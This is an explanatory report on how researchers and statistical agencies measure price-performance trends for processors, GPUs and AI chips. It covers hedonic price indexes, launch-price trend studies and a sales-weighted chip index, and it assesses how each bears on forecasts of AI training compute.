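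The third row shows that hedonic regression alone does not solve the problem. Clock speeds stopped rising after 2004 because chips were getting too hot, so Intel put several cores on each chip and improved their design. A regression on clock speed, core count and other characteristics found little improvement in quality, while SPEC scores kept rising. Byrne and colleagues argue that the estimates of slower price declines can be right only if SPEC scores are badly wrong or buyers cared little about performance, and they find both implausible.

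However, the characteristics explain a little over 70% of the variation in prices, compared with about 45% for the SPEC score. Buyers were evidently paying for things the score did not capture. The fall of 42% a year is therefore less certain than the conclusion that the PPI fell too slowly.

A 42% fall in a hedonic index also does not mean that the price per unit of performance fell by 42%. From 2009 to 2013, the regressions give a *b* of about 2.6 or more, so a chip with a 10% higher score cost at least 28% more. If a new chip offered twice the performance at the same price, the regression would show a price fall of more than 80%, although the price per unit of performance had halved.

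Two other figures from the study allow a rough estimate of performance per dollar. On SPEC's test of many tasks at once, the performance of new desktop chips rose by 29% a year from 2004 to 2013. Their average list price at launch fell by 11% a year from 2000 to 2013. Performance per dollar therefore grew by about 45% a year (1.29 ÷ 0.89 = 1.45), which means the price of a given level of performance fell by about 31% a year. Performance per dollar is more relevant to a forecast of training compute than the hedonic rate.

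### Changes to the producer price index

Sawyer and So, economists at the BLS, also recognised the problem. In *A New Approach for Quality Adjusting PPI Microprocessors* (2017), they attribute the slowdown in the index to a change in pricing by a major producer. The BLS introduced a hedonic regression for desktop processors, starting with data for January 2018 (*PPI Introduces Hedonic Price Estimation for Integrated Microcircuits Indexes*, 2018), and extended the approach to servers from July of that year (*PPI Introduces Hedonic Price Estimation for Server Microprocessors*, 2018).

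The BLS runs each regression on data from two consecutive quarters. It chooses the characteristics by testing which combination best predicts the prices of chips left out of the calculation, but it always includes a benchmark score because benchmarks can capture improvements that the other characteristics miss. It uses PassMark for desktop chips and SPEC for server chips. Its first estimates were that desktop chip prices rose 0.7% in a quarter and server chip prices did not change.

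According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *PPI Modifies Hedonic Quality Adjustment for Microprocessors* (2024), the agency began correcting for a statistical bias in January 2024. The regression predicts the logarithm of a price, and simply converting the result back to dollars gives the wrong average. The corrected formula is:

price change = *e*^*d* × (τ₂ ÷ τ₁) − 1

Here τ₁ and τ₂ are the averages of *e* raised to the regression's errors in the first and second quarters. The correction matters only if the errors are spread differently in the two quarters.

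Adams and Sawyer tested this type of regression on simulated chips, each with a price that never changed. With the small number of chips available, its results were less erratic than those of more complex versions, but possibly more biased.

Adams and Sawyer also report that the average PassMark score of Intel chips priced between $200 and $299 rose from 3,484 in early 2009 to 11,221 in late 2019, or 11–12% a year. These averages include older chips still on sale. Even so, the rise is far slower than the SPEC-based estimates for 2004 to 2013, probably in part because the benchmarks and chips differ.

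### Coyle and Hampton's series

Coyle and Hampton (2023), in *Twenty-first century progress in computing*, extend Nordhaus's approach to 2022 but price processors rather than whole computers. They wanted to know whether slower progress in computing could explain the weaker productivity growth in many countries since the mid-2000s.

They use three versions of the SPEC benchmark, from 2000, 2006 and 2017. Each has separate tests for whole-number (integer) and floating-point calculations, and separate scores for how fast a machine completes one task ("speed") and how much work it does when running several copies of a task at once ("rate"). Only the rate score fully reflects extra cores.

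Coyle and Hampton join the versions by using machines that have scores on more than one. For example, a Cisco server scored 9.86 on the 2017 integer speed test and 83 on the 2006 test. Multiplying every 2017 score by 83 ÷ 9.86 puts it on the 2006 scale, so a machine that scored 19.72 on the 2017 test gets a score of 166. This assumes that the ratio between two machines' scores is the same on both tests. SPEC warns that no formula converts scores from one version to another for all systems.

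Release prices were harder to find. PassMark's website shows current prices, so Coyle and Hampton collected old copies of its processor page from the Internet Archive, roughly one per year. PassMark's prices appear to come from Amazon and eBay. Coyle and Hampton added prices from TechPowerUp and CPU-World, two hardware websites where contributors enter the prices, and averaged the sources where they disagreed. They had almost 8,000 performance observations for the integer rate test but could match only 299 to a price.

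They convert prices to 2021 dollars and then to a cost per computation, using the same assumptions as Nordhaus. They then fit a line to the logarithm of that cost, with bends at 2005 and 2015. They chose 2005 because by then engineers could no longer pack more transistors into a chip without increasing its power use, and 2015 to space the bends about evenly.

The paper labels its rates as percentages, but they are base-10 logarithms multiplied by 100. A listed rate of 19.5 for the cost of computation means computations per dollar grow by a factor of 10^0.195 = 1.57 a year. The table converts the rates into ordinary yearly growth.

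| SPEC score | 2000–2005 | 2005–2015 | 2015–2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integer, rate | 80% | 29% | 12% |
| Integer, speed | 29% | 15% | 6% |
| Floating-point, rate | 82% | 27% | 10% |
| Floating-point, speed | 43% | 21% | -13% |
| Average of the four | 57% | 23% | 3% |

The average for 2015 to 2022 is so low mainly because floating-point speed became more expensive. The other three scores average 9% a year. Coyle and Hampton suggest that demand from AI and other heavy computing may have pushed up the price of suitable machines, and that supply problems from 2020 may have raised it further.

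The four-score average implies that prices fell by 19% a year between 2005 and 2015, less than half the rate in Byrne and colleagues' preferred index. Coyle and Hampton divide cost by performance, so their result does not depend on how steeply prices rise with performance across chips. Their sample also includes many servers.

### When the slowdown began

Coyle and Hampton date the slowdown to the mid-2010s and conclude that it came too late to explain weak productivity. Their main results fit that date poorly, since growth in performance per dollar had already fallen after 2005, from 57% to 23% a year. The estimates in their appendix, which instead let the trend change in 2006, 2013 and 2017, support it better. In those estimates, performance per dollar grows by an average of 41% a year before 2006 and 33% a year from 2006 to 2013, then falls by about 4% a year until 2017 and grows by 16%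 a year afterwards.

Moving the bends changes the estimated trend from a lasting slowdown to a pause followed by a partial recovery. A forecaster extrapolating the latest trend in 2022 would have used 3% a year from one version and 16% from the other. Over ten years, those rates compound to gains of about 1.4 times and 4.4 times.

The comparison with official prices is also weaker than it looks, because the PPI series that Coyle and Hampton use covers "other semiconductor devices", a category that includes parts such as wafers and heat sinks. That series fell by about 6% a year before 2005, 5% from 2005 to 2015 and 3% afterwards. The PPI for microprocessors fell by 48% a year from 2000 to 2004. The pre-2005 gap in Coyle and Hampton's comparison is therefore weak evidence of how well the BLS measured processor prices.

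### Graphics chips and cloud computing

For GPUs, Coyle and Hampton use Epoch AI's data on FP32 speed and prices. Performance per constant dollar grew by 39% a year from 2006 to 2015 and by 21% from 2015 to 2022. GPU improvement also slowed, but it remained much faster than that of ordinary processors.

Combining the two kinds of chip requires knowing how much computing each does, and no such statistics exist. Coyle and Hampton therefore try three assumptions. If the GPU share of computing rises from 1% in 2006 to 5% in 2022, computations per dollar grow by 4% a year after 2015. If it reaches 50% instead, growth is 21% a year. If it follows the GPU share in the Top500 list of supercomputers, which reaches 45%, growth is 15% a year.

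Amazon's hourly prices for two popular sizes of virtual machine in the UK, adjusted for inflation and hardware improvements, fell fastest around late 2013, when new competitors entered the market. They fell more slowly after the mid-2010s. The timing suggests that competition, as well as hardware costs, affected these prices.

### Using official series in forecasts

Official indexes cover long periods and appear regularly. The BEA's computer index goes back to 1969, and the PPI is monthly. The BLS also publishes its equations and changes of method, which helps forecasters interpret changes in trend. For example, the PPI for desktop processors uses matching for the years before 2018 and hedonic regression for later ones, so a change in trend at that point may come entirely from the new method.

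A price index gives only percentage changes, so a forecaster needs a known price and speed for at least one date to convert it into operations per dollar. The index also tracks improvements in benchmark scores, core counts and similar features rather than in FLOP. The BLS notices from 2018 and 2024 describe regressions for desktop, notebook and server microprocessors, and none mentions separate GPUs or other AI chips.

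Processor prices are a poor substitute for the missing GPU prices. In Coyle and Hampton's main estimates, performance per dollar rose from 2015 to 2022 by a factor of about 1.25 for ordinary processors and about 3.7 for GPUs. Applying the processor trend to AI training over those years would have underestimated the gain by a factor of about three.

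## Performance per dollar of graphics chips at launch prices

For AI chips, forecasters use time series that researchers have compiled from GPU specifications and launch prices. Estimates of annual growth in GPU price-performance range from about 15% to more than 40%. They differ mostly because researchers included different chips and counted different kinds of operations.

### How researchers build the series

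Researchers start with a list of chips and look up each one's peak speed in a chosen number format, usually on the manufacturer's specification sheet. They find the launch price, convert it to constant dollars and divide the speed by it. Then they fit a straight line to the logarithms of the results:

ln(FLOP/s per dollar) = *a* + *b* × release year + error

The slope *b* is a continuous growth rate, as in Nordhaus's study, so a slope of 0.282 means growth of 33% a year, or a doubling every 2.46 years.

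The logarithm matters because the newest chips offer at least a hundred times as many FLOP/s per dollar as the oldest, so they would almost entirely determine a fit to the raw numbers. On a logarithmic scale, a chip that costs twice what the trend predicts has the same error whether it came out in 2008 or 2024.

Each chip counts once in the trend line, however many were sold, so a card that hardly anyone bought has as much influence as the H100. The trend therefore describes the chips on offer, which may differ from the ones buyers spent most of their money on.

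Our World in Data's FP32 series covers GPUs that developers used to train notable AI models or that manufacturers designed for machine learning, with prices in 2024 dollars. It excludes Google's AI chips, tensor processing units (TPUs). Steven Ponce's chart of the data shows 51 GPUs. The best price-performance rises from roughly 500 million FLOP/s per dollar in 2008, for NVIDIA's GTX 280, to more than 50 billion in 2022, for AMD's RX 7900 XTX. That is an increase of about a hundredfold in 14 years, or 39% a year. Our World in Data describes the speeds as AI benchmark results, but the Epoch AI database it uses lists technical specifications.

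### Estimates from 2017 to 2023

In 2017, AI Impacts checked whether the long-run growth in computing power per dollar was continuing. It collected FP32 speeds and launch prices for NVIDIA and AMD GPUs and Intel's Xeon Phi processors, mostly from Wikipedia, and read the growth off a chart of the cheapest hardware available at each date. The gain was between threefold in eight years and tenfold in ten years, so AI Impacts estimated a tenfold gain every 10 to 16 years, or 15–26% a year.

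As a check, AI Impacts used archived copies of PassMark's web page of best-value GPUs. The highest-ranked entries appeared and disappeared in ways that suggested errors, so it tracked the 95th percentile of the top 50. Benchmark performance per dollar on that measure doubled every 3.7 years, or grew tenfold every 12 years. The prices date from when the Internet Archive saved each page, so they include discounts on older cards.

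AI Impacts warns that the remaining errors in its data probably push its estimate towards what the researchers expected. It found many of its mistakes by searching for the causes of unbelievable results. Mistakes that led to believable results would have been harder to notice, which is a risk for anyone who collects prices by hand.

Marius Hobbhahn and Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI published a much larger study in 2022. They merged two existing lists of GPUs, removed duplicates, and dropped chips from before 2006, which were poorly suited to general computing and had listed speeds that mostly could not be verified. This left 470 chips from NVIDIA, AMD and Intel, released up to 2021. The chips' FP32 price-performance doubled every 2.46 years, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.24 to 2.72 years.

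The doubling time was different for smaller groups of chips. It was 2.07 years for 26 GPUs that researchers had used to train milestone AI models, and 2.95 years for the chips with the most FLOP/s per dollar in each month.

Hobbhahn and Besiroglu considered a doubling time of about 2.5 years the best estimate of the hardware trend. In their data, the older machine-learning GPUs offered middling value, while the newer ones were among the best. If AI laboratories put increasing effort into buying good chips, the chips they used would have improved faster than GPUs in general. The machine-learning sample also has only 26 chips, so the confidence interval for its doubling time is wide, at 1.54 to 3.13 years (57% to 25% growth a year). The estimate for all GPUs falls well within that range.

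Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023) gives similar results with newer chips. The FP32 price-performance of 33 machine-learning chips released since 2010 doubled every 2.1 years, compared with 2.5 years for general GPUs.

Some of the 33 chips, including Google's TPUs, had no launch price because customers could only rent them. For these, the researchers took Google Cloud's rents on 3 July 2023 and subtracted an assumed 40% profit margin. To make the other chips comparable, they spread each launch price over an assumed life of two years. This assumption does not affect the growth rate because it is the same for every chip, but using 2023 rents for older chips might. If the rent for a 2017 chip had fallen by 2023, the chip would look like better value than it was at launch, and the estimated trend would be too flat.

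### NVIDIA's data-centre chips to 2025

The most recent of these studies covers only data-centre GPUs, the type of chip that AI companies mainly buy. In *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026) listed 102 that NVIDIA released between 2007 and 2025 and found launch prices for 68.

NVIDIA usually announces no retail price for its fastest chips, and large customers negotiate bulk deals. The researchers therefore took prices from the hardware databases TechPowerUp and VideoCardz, from Epoch AI and from other websites. For the B300, one of the newest chips, they had to estimate the price from the price of a platform containing several GPUs. They describe the launch price of such a chip as more a theoretical notion than an officially published number.

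The table shows their yearly growth rates, including those with sparsity, the zero-skipping feature.

| Measure | Growth per year | Growth per dollar per year |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit speed | 62% | 41% |
| 16-bit speed with sparsity | 73% | 50% |
| 32-bit speed | 51% | 31% |
| 32-bit speed with sparsity | 61% | 40% |
| Memory capacity | 23% | 9% |
| Memory bandwidth | 23% | 8% |

Speed per dollar grew more slowly than speed itself because launch prices rose by 15% a year. The launch price of each year's fastest chip rose by 23% a year, and speed per dollar for these chips grew two to three percentage points more slowly than for the full range of chips.

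The rates with sparsity are a poor basis for a forecast. NVIDIA introduced the feature in 2020, and it doubles the listed speed of the chips that have it. Fitting one line through chips from before and after 2020 makes this one-time doubling look like faster yearly growth.

Memory bandwidth per dollar, where bandwidth is the rate at which a chip can move data in and out of its memory, grew by only 8% a year. Training steps limited by bandwidth have therefore become cheaper much more slowly than one would expect from peak speeds.

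Del Sozzo and colleagues use current dollars. If inflation averaged 2.5% a year, which is roughly right for the period, their 16-bit estimate comes to about 44% a year in constant dollars and the 32-bit estimate to about 35%.

### Why the estimates differ

The table below brings the main estimates together. Those of Del Sozzo and colleagues are in current dollars.

| Study | Chips | Years | Number format | Doubling time | Growth per year |
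|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, 2017 | cheapest available | to 2017 | FP32 | 3.0–4.8 years | 15–26% |
| Epoch AI, 2022 | 470, all types | 2006–2021 | FP32 | 2.46 years | 33% |
| Epoch AI, 2022 | 57, best value each month | 2006–2021 | FP32 | 2.95 years | 26% |
| Epoch AI, 2022 | 26, machine learning | 2006–2021 | FP32 | 2.07 years | 40% |
| Epoch AI, 2023 | 33, machine learning | 2010–2023 | FP32 | 2.1 years | 39% |
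| Del Sozzo and colleagues | 68, NVIDIA data-centre | 2007–2025 | 16-bit | 2.0 years | 41% |
| Del Sozzo and colleagues | 68, NVIDIA data-centre | 2007–2025 | 32-bit | 2.5 years | 31% |

AI Impacts estimates a tenfold gain in performance per dollar every 10 to 16 years, which is much slower than the 2.46-year doubling time for all GPUs. Its estimate tracks only the cheapest hardware for a given level of performance, so the closest match in Epoch AI's 2022 study is the trend for the best-value chip each month. That trend implies a tenfold gain every 9.8 years, with an interval of 8.5 to 11.7 years that overlaps with the lower end of AI Impacts' range. The average can rise faster than the best when poor-value chips catch up, so the two studies disagree less than they seem to.

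AMD's RX 7900 XTX, a consumer card, and NVIDIA's H100, a data-centre chip, have almost the same peak FP32 speed, at 6.1 × 10¹³ and 6.7 × 10¹³ FLOP/s. The AMD card gives more than 50 billion FLOP/s per dollar, while an H100 at $26,000 gives 2.6 billion, about a twentieth as much. In 16-bit formats, the H100's Tensor Cores reduce the AMD card's advantage per dollar to a factor of about three.

Large training runs also need plenty of memory and fast connections between chips, which price-performance doesn't measure. According to Epoch AI's 2023 study, the H100's dedicated links to other GPUs carry seven times as much data as the standard connection. If a sample contains mostly consumer cards in its early years and mostly data-centre chips later, its price-performance will grow more slowly than that of either group.

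Prices also rose at different rates in the two markets. In Epoch AI's 2022 study, speed doubled every 2.31 years and speed per dollar doubled every 2.46 years, which implies that launch prices rose by only about 2% a year. Prices for NVIDIA's data-centre chips rose by 15% a year.

Del Sozzo and colleagues compare their results with Epoch AI's finding of 30% annual growth in price-performance for both FP16 and FP32. Epoch AI fits a separate line to each number format and keeps Tensor Cores apart from general-purpose units. Its growth rates therefore exclude the jump in price-performance when AI developers switch to a faster format.

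Del Sozzo and colleagues instead follow the fastest available option. Their 16-bit series uses FP32 speed for chips released before 2016, because those chips had no faster way to do 16-bit arithmetic. It then uses FP16 speed and, from 2017, the speed of Tensor Cores. This is closer to what AI developers experienced, but some of the 41% growth comes from those two switches.

Their 32-bit series also switches in 2020 to TF32, a Tensor Core format that replaces FP32 in AI work but has only 19 bits. On the A100, NVIDIA's main data-centre GPU of 2020, TF32 is about eight times as fast as ordinary FP32. The 32-bit rate of 31% a year is still almost the same as Epoch AI's 30%. This is partly a coincidence, because both speeds and prices rose much faster in the NVIDIA sample.

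Del Sozzo and colleagues left about a third of their chips out of the per-dollar estimates because they had no price for them, and AI Impacts excluded many for the same reason. Epoch AI's 2022 study includes a partial check. GPUs with a known price tended to be faster than the rest, but their speeds followed almost the same trend as those of a set of 1,848 GPUs with or without a price. This suggests that the missing chips did not distort the growth in speed, though their prices may have followed a different trend.

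Epoch AI's hardware database includes a GPU or TPU as machine-learning hardware if someone used it to train a notable model or a major cloud company rents it out for such work. Chips that failed in the market are therefore less likely to appear. The confidence intervals in these studies do not account for this selection effect or for errors in the prices.

### Transistors, matrix circuits and shorter numbers

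AI chips have become faster mainly because manufacturers have fitted more transistors on each chip, designers have added circuits for multiplying matrices, and developers have moved to number formats with fewer bits.

Epoch AI estimated in 2023 that the number of transistors on a machine-learning chip doubled every 2.9 years, while FP32 speed doubled every 2.3 years. More transistors could therefore account for about four-fifths of the growth in FP32 speed, measured in doublings. Most of the increase in transistor count must have come from smaller transistors, since chip area grew only slightly before reaching 858 square millimetres, the most that current manufacturing equipment can print. Clock speeds showed no significant trend.

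Tensor Cores do more arithmetic per clock cycle than general-purpose cores, which do one multiplication and one addition. According to Del Sozzo and colleagues, a first-generation Tensor Core did 64 of each per cycle, enough to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices and add a third.

The table gives peak speeds, in FLOP/s, that Epoch AI lists for five NVIDIA data-centre GPUs. We can use them to separate the effect of using fewer bits per number from the effect of using Tensor Cores.

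| Chip | Year | FP32, general units | FP16, general units | 16-bit, Tensor Cores | Fastest 16-bit speed relative to FP32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P100 | 2016 | 1.1 × 10¹³ | 2.1 × 10¹³ | none | 2 |
| V100 | 2017 | 1.6 × 10¹³ | 3.1 × 10¹³ | 1.2 × 10¹⁴ | 8 |
| A100 | 2020 | 1.9 × 10¹³ | 7.8 × 10¹³ | 3.1 × 10¹⁴ | 16 |
| H100 | 2022 | 6.7 × 10¹³ | 1.3 × 10¹⁴ | 9.9 × 10¹⁴ | 15 |
| B200 | 2024 | 6.2 × 10¹³ | not listed separately | 2.2 × 10¹⁵ | 35 |

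On the V100, halving the number of bits doubled the peak speed, and using Tensor Cores multiplied it by another four. Moving from FP32 on a P100 to 16-bit Tensor Cores on a B200 eight years later increased peak speed by a factor of about 200. Faster general-purpose units account for a factor of nearly 6, and halving the bits accounts for a factor of 2. The remaining factor of about 18 comes from Tensor Cores and the growing share of the chip's resources that NVIDIA gave them.

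The split is only approximate, because smaller transistors also made room for the Tensor Cores. The factor of nearly 6 for the general-purpose units works out to 24% a year. That is close to the growth in raw operations per second of roughly 20% a year that Epoch AI gave when it launched its hardware database. Epoch AI counted Tensor Cores and shorter number formats as additional gains.

The studies differ in how much of the improvement in price-performance they attribute to number formats. AI Impacts used only FP32, so its estimate includes no gain from shorter formats. Epoch AI's 2022 study of 91 GPUs found that FP16 price-performance doubled about every 2.3 years, which was not significantly different from the rate for FP32. The study also lists Bergal's 2019 estimates of the doubling time, which are 4.4 years for FP32, 3.0 for FP16 and 1.8 for FP16 with combined multiplication and addition.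 The last estimate is based on only nine data points.

The 2023 study reports a much larger gain because it compares formats on the same chip. On average, 16-bit arithmetic on Tensor Cores was about 8 times as fast as FP32, and 8-bit whole-number arithmetic was about 13 times as fast. At the FP32 trend of one doubling every 2.3 years, an eightfold gain equals about seven years of progress. These ratios combine the effects of fewer bits and Tensor Cores.

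The choice of number format can change which chip offers the best value. Epoch AI found that the RX 7900 XTX had the best price-performance in FP32, but NVIDIA's RTX 4090, another consumer card, did about ten times as many 4-bit operations per dollar.

Del Sozzo and colleagues criticise Huang's law, a popular trend in AI chip performance that depends on shorter number formats, though they do not calculate those formats' separate contribution. The law is named after NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang. In a 2024 version, NVIDIA reported a thousandfold gain in eight years, from 19 trillion FLOP/s on the P100 to 20,000 trillion on the B200. The P100 figure is for 16-bit numbers, while the B200 figure is for 4-bit numbers with sparsity. Sparsity accounts for a factor of 2 and the shorter format for a factor of about 4. Without these two factors, the gain is about 130-fold, and yearly growth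 falls from 138% to 84%.

Developers can gain only once from each reduction in the number of bits used per number, such as the move from 16 to 8. From 4 bits, only two more halvings are possible, and accuracy would suffer long before numbers were reduced to a single bit. Converting a model's numbers to a very short format also takes extra computation, and training often needs more precision than running a finished model.

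Gains from matrix circuits can continue for longer. The switch from general-purpose units to Tensor Cores was a single jump, but the Tensor Cores' 16-bit speed then rose about 18-fold between the V100 and the B200. However, some of that increase came from using more silicon, which costs more, because the B200 joins two pieces of silicon. NVIDIA has also cut back on 64-bit arithmetic, which scientific computing needs more than AI does, but a designer can reassign that space only once.

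### What the newest chips changed

Estimates made before 2025 describe a period when FP32 was still a reasonable measure of progress in GPUs, but FP32 no longer works well for AI chips. The B200's FP32 speed is slightly lower than the H100's, while its 16-bit speed is more than twice as high. An FP32 series would therefore show performance per dollar falling from the H100 to the B200, unless the B200 launched at a lower price.

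In 2022, Hobbhahn and Besiroglu considered a doubling time below two years implausible for GPU price-performance. Del Sozzo and colleagues estimate a doubling time of 2.0 years for 16-bit performance in current dollars, or about 1.9 after adjusting for inflation. Epoch AI's 2026 index, which weights chips by sales, gives 1.7 years for 2023 to 2025. Both results suggest that the earlier FP32 estimate of 2.5 years is too long for the chips that AI companies now buy, though neither disproves it for FP32.

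AI Impacts' 2017 trend was a worse forecast for AI hardware. At a tenfold gain every 10 to 16 years, performance per dollar would have increased about four to eight times between 2016 and 2025, but Epoch AI finds that NVIDIA's GB300 is 37 times as cost-effective as the P100. The 2017 estimate used FP32 speeds for the cheapest hardware, so it could not reflect the arrival of Tensor Cores that year.

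Del Sozzo and colleagues doubt that the faster recent trends they found will continue at the same pace, because gains from shorter number formats and from joining pieces of silicon may soon diminish.

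## What buyers have paid for AI chips and data centres since 2023

Epoch AI's August 2026 index weights each chip by how much buyers spent on it, unlike the launch-price trends. It covers 24 chips from NVIDIA, AMD, Google, Amazon and the Chinese companies Huawei and Cambricon, for every quarter from 2023 through 2025.

### How the sales-weighted index works

For each quarter, Epoch AI estimates how many of each chip buyers purchased. It adds up the peak bit-operations per second of all those chips and divides the total by what they cost, in constant 2025 dollars:

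performance per dollar = Σ (bit-operations per second × units) ÷ Σ (price × units)

The symbol Σ means the sum over all 24 chips. The result is the chips' average performance per dollar, weighted by each chip's share of spending.

The table shows the calculation for the first and last quarters. A score of 1 is the performance per dollar of an H100 at its 2025 price of $26,000. The last column is each chip's score multiplied by the spending on it, which is what the same performance would have cost in H100s at that price. The GB200 and GB300 are part of Blackwell, the NVIDIA generation after the H100. Trainium2 is an Amazon chip, and the TPU v6e is a Google chip.

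| Quarter | Chip | Score | Spending, $ billion | Performance, in $ billion of H100s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 2023 | A100 | 0.63 | 0.76 | 0.48 |
| Q1 2023 | H100/H200 | 0.80 | 1.83 | 1.46 |
| Q1 2023 | Other | 1.28 | 1.19 | 1.52 |
| **Q1 2023** | **All chips** | **0.92** | **3.78** | **3.47** |
| Q4 2025 | H100/H200 | 1.00 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Q4 2025 | GB200 | 1.76 | 15.51 | 27.30 |
| Q4 2025 | GB300 | 2.33 | 32.03 | 74.63 |
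| Q4 2025 | Trainium2 | 4.38 | 1.34 | 5.87 |
| Q4 2025 | TPU v6e | 5.88 | 1.63 | 9.58 |
| Q4 2025 | Other | 2.42 | 9.00 | 21.78 |
| **Q4 2025** | **All chips** | **2.32** | **60.12** | **139.77** |

A dollar bought 5.6 × 10¹¹ bit-operations per second in the first quarter of 2023 and 1.4 × 10¹² in the last quarter of 2025, about 2.5 times as much.

### Why the trend is steeper than the endpoints suggest

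The two quarters are 2.75 years apart, so growth between them was (2.32 ÷ 0.92)^(1/2.75) = 1.40, or 40% a year. Epoch AI's figure of 49% comes from fitting a straight line to the logarithms of the values for all twelve quarters. Its 90% confidence interval is 36% to 66%.

The fitted line starts at 0.71 and ends at 2.14. The actual figure is 29% above the line in the first quarter but only 9% above it in the last, so growth calculated from the endpoints alone is slower. In early 2023, nearly a third of spending went to chips in the "other" category, which includes most of Google's TPUs and scored 1.28. Buyers then moved to the H100, which scored about 0.8, and the index fell to 0.87. Measured from the second quarter of 2023 instead of the first, growth to the end of 2025 is 48% a year.

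Growth in performance per dollar was also uneven. It was only 6% a year until mid-2024, when most of the money still went to the H100 and H200. It then roughly doubled each year as buyers switched to Blackwell chips, which made up 79% of spending by the end of 2025. In the last quarter the index rose by less than 3%.

So the twelve quarters include only one complete change of generation. A forecaster who extrapolates the 49% assumes that NVIDIA will keep releasing generations about as often, with similar gains per dollar.

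### Where the prices come from

Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes how its researchers estimated prices from press reports, analysts' figures and statements by executives. The table gives their ranges for some of the main chips.

| Chip | Estimated price | Whose margin it includes |
|---|---|---|
| A100, 2022–2023 | $10,000–15,000 | NVIDIA's |
| H100/H200, 2023 | $27,000–35,000 | NVIDIA's |
| H100/H200, 2025 | $22,000–30,000 | NVIDIA's |
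| GB200 | $33,000–42,000 | NVIDIA's |
| GB300 | $38,000–49,000 | NVIDIA's |
| TPU v6e | $3,400–5,000 | Broadcom's, as Google's supplier |
| TPU v7 | $9,800–14,700 | Broadcom's, as Google's supplier |
| Trainium2 | about $4,000 | Amazon's suppliers' |

The H100 has some of the best price evidence, but the sources still disagree. NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in late 2025 that the company had earned $100 billion from selling 4 million GPUs of the H100's generation outside China, or $25,000 each. Epoch AI's breakdown of NVIDIA's revenue gives about $126 billion, which suggests an average nearer $30,000. In September 2024, SemiAnalysis put the H100's price at $20,000 to $23,000 after a recent cut. Public listings for complete H100 servers, which also include ordinary processors, memory and networking, were around $35,000 per GPU.

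Epoch AI estimates how many chips NVIDIA sold by dividing NVIDIA's revenue by these prices. If a price is too high, the estimated number of chips will be too low, but estimated spending will still be about right. The error therefore affects the index mainly through the chip's performance per dollar.

Huang said that NVIDIA had shipped 3 million Blackwell GPUs outside China by October 2025, while Epoch AI's model gives 2.54 million. The model's Blackwell prices may be too high, in which case performance per dollar grew faster than the index shows. The model may also assign too little of NVIDIA's revenue to Blackwell.

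### How sensitive the growth rate is

The table shows what happens to the fitted growth rate when the quarterly figures are recalculated under different assumptions.

| Assumption | Growth per year |
|---|---|
| As published | 49% |
| Only NVIDIA's A100, H100/H200, H20, GB200 and GB300 | 48% |
| H100/H200 at $25,000 in every year | 42% |
| GB300 no faster than the GB200 | 40% |
| H100/H200 at $25,000 and GB300 no faster than the GB200 | 33% |

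The NVIDIA-only version avoids mixing NVIDIA's sale prices with procurement costs for Google's and Amazon's chips. Excluding those chips lowers the last quarter's score from 2.32 to 2.13 but hardly changes the growth rate, because most of the money went to NVIDIA throughout.

The difference in margins affects comparisons between chips. A TPU v6e costs roughly $1,750 to make, and Google pays about $4,100 for it. If Google paid a 75% margin, close to NVIDIA's, the chip would cost $7,000 and its score would fall from 5.9 to 3.4. That would still be well above the GB300's 2.3, so the difference in margins explains only part of the TPU's advantage on paper.

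The right price to use in a forecast depends on who is training the model. Google pays procurement cost for the TPUs it trains on. Anthropic, the main outside user of Trainium2, pays Amazon for access, so Amazon's cost of $4,000 per chip is a poor guide to Anthropic's costs. Epoch AI plans to change how it treats TPUs as Google starts selling them to other companies (Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*).

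A shift in sales can also move the index without any change in prices. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the computing power of the TPUs that Broadcom shipped doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026. If TPUs gain a larger share of spending at current prices, the average will rise.

The H100's price matters because the chip dominated sales in 2023 and 2024. In the index, its assumed price falls from $30,000 to $26,000, while a January 2026 edition of Epoch AI's sales data used $25,000 throughout. The flat price makes chips bought in 2023 look like better value, so any improvement since then looks smaller.

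The index uses a single price for each of the other chips throughout the period. In 2025, the technology news site Tom's Hardware cited a DigiTimes report that NVIDIA had raised the prices of the H200 and B200, and that server makers had raised theirs by up to 15%. If Blackwell chips cost 15% more in the last quarter of 2025 than their price in the index, the score for that quarter falls to 2.08.

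The choice of number format has a similar effect. Epoch AI's scores and prices imply that the GB300 performs about 1.5 times as many bit-operations per second as the GB200. If that gain is only in 4-bit arithmetic, a developer who trains in 8-bit or 16-bit formats does not benefit, and growth falls to 40% a year. The index also uses peak speeds, so the gain on a real training run could be higher or lower.

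Combining the flat H100 price with the slower GB300 lowers growth to 33% a year, which is below the published interval. For training compute, a range of about 33% to 50% a year seems more realistic for this period than 49% alone.

### Margins and memory

A chip's price depends on what it costs to make and on the seller's gross margin, which is the share of revenue left after production costs:

price = production cost ÷ (1 − gross margin)

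Epoch AI estimates that a B200 costs about $6,400 to make. At a 75% margin, it would sell for $25,600. At a 60% margin, roughly what Broadcom earns on TPUs, it would sell for $16,000, giving buyers 60% more performance per dollar. Strong competition could therefore cut prices considerably, but lower margins are a one-time gain and cannot sustain a long-term fall in prices.

There has been little sign of such a fall. NVIDIA (2025) reported a company-wide gross margin of 74.6% for the quarter that ended in October 2024 and 73.4% a year later. The margin was 74.8% in the quarter to October 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*.

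The largest production cost of AI chips is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacks of memory chips placed next to the processor. Epoch AI estimates that HBM's share of component costs across NVIDIA, AMD, Google and Amazon chips rose from 52% in early 2024 to 63% in late 2025. If the cost estimates for all components are off in the directions that would change this share most, the 2025 share could be anywhere from 54% to 73%. Total spending on components rose from $22 billion in 2024 to $52 billion in 2025, and HBM accounted for about $20 billion of the increase.

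Much of that increase came from putting more memory on each chip. The B300 has 288 gigabytes of HBM, compared with 141 on the H200. Supply also tightened. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) explains that the main bottleneck in late 2024 was packaging, the step that joins the processor to its memory. The manufacturer TSMC then expanded its packaging capacity, and memory became the bottleneck in 2025. The three companies that make HBM, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, had sold nearly all they could produce, and Epoch AI expects the shortage to last through 2027.

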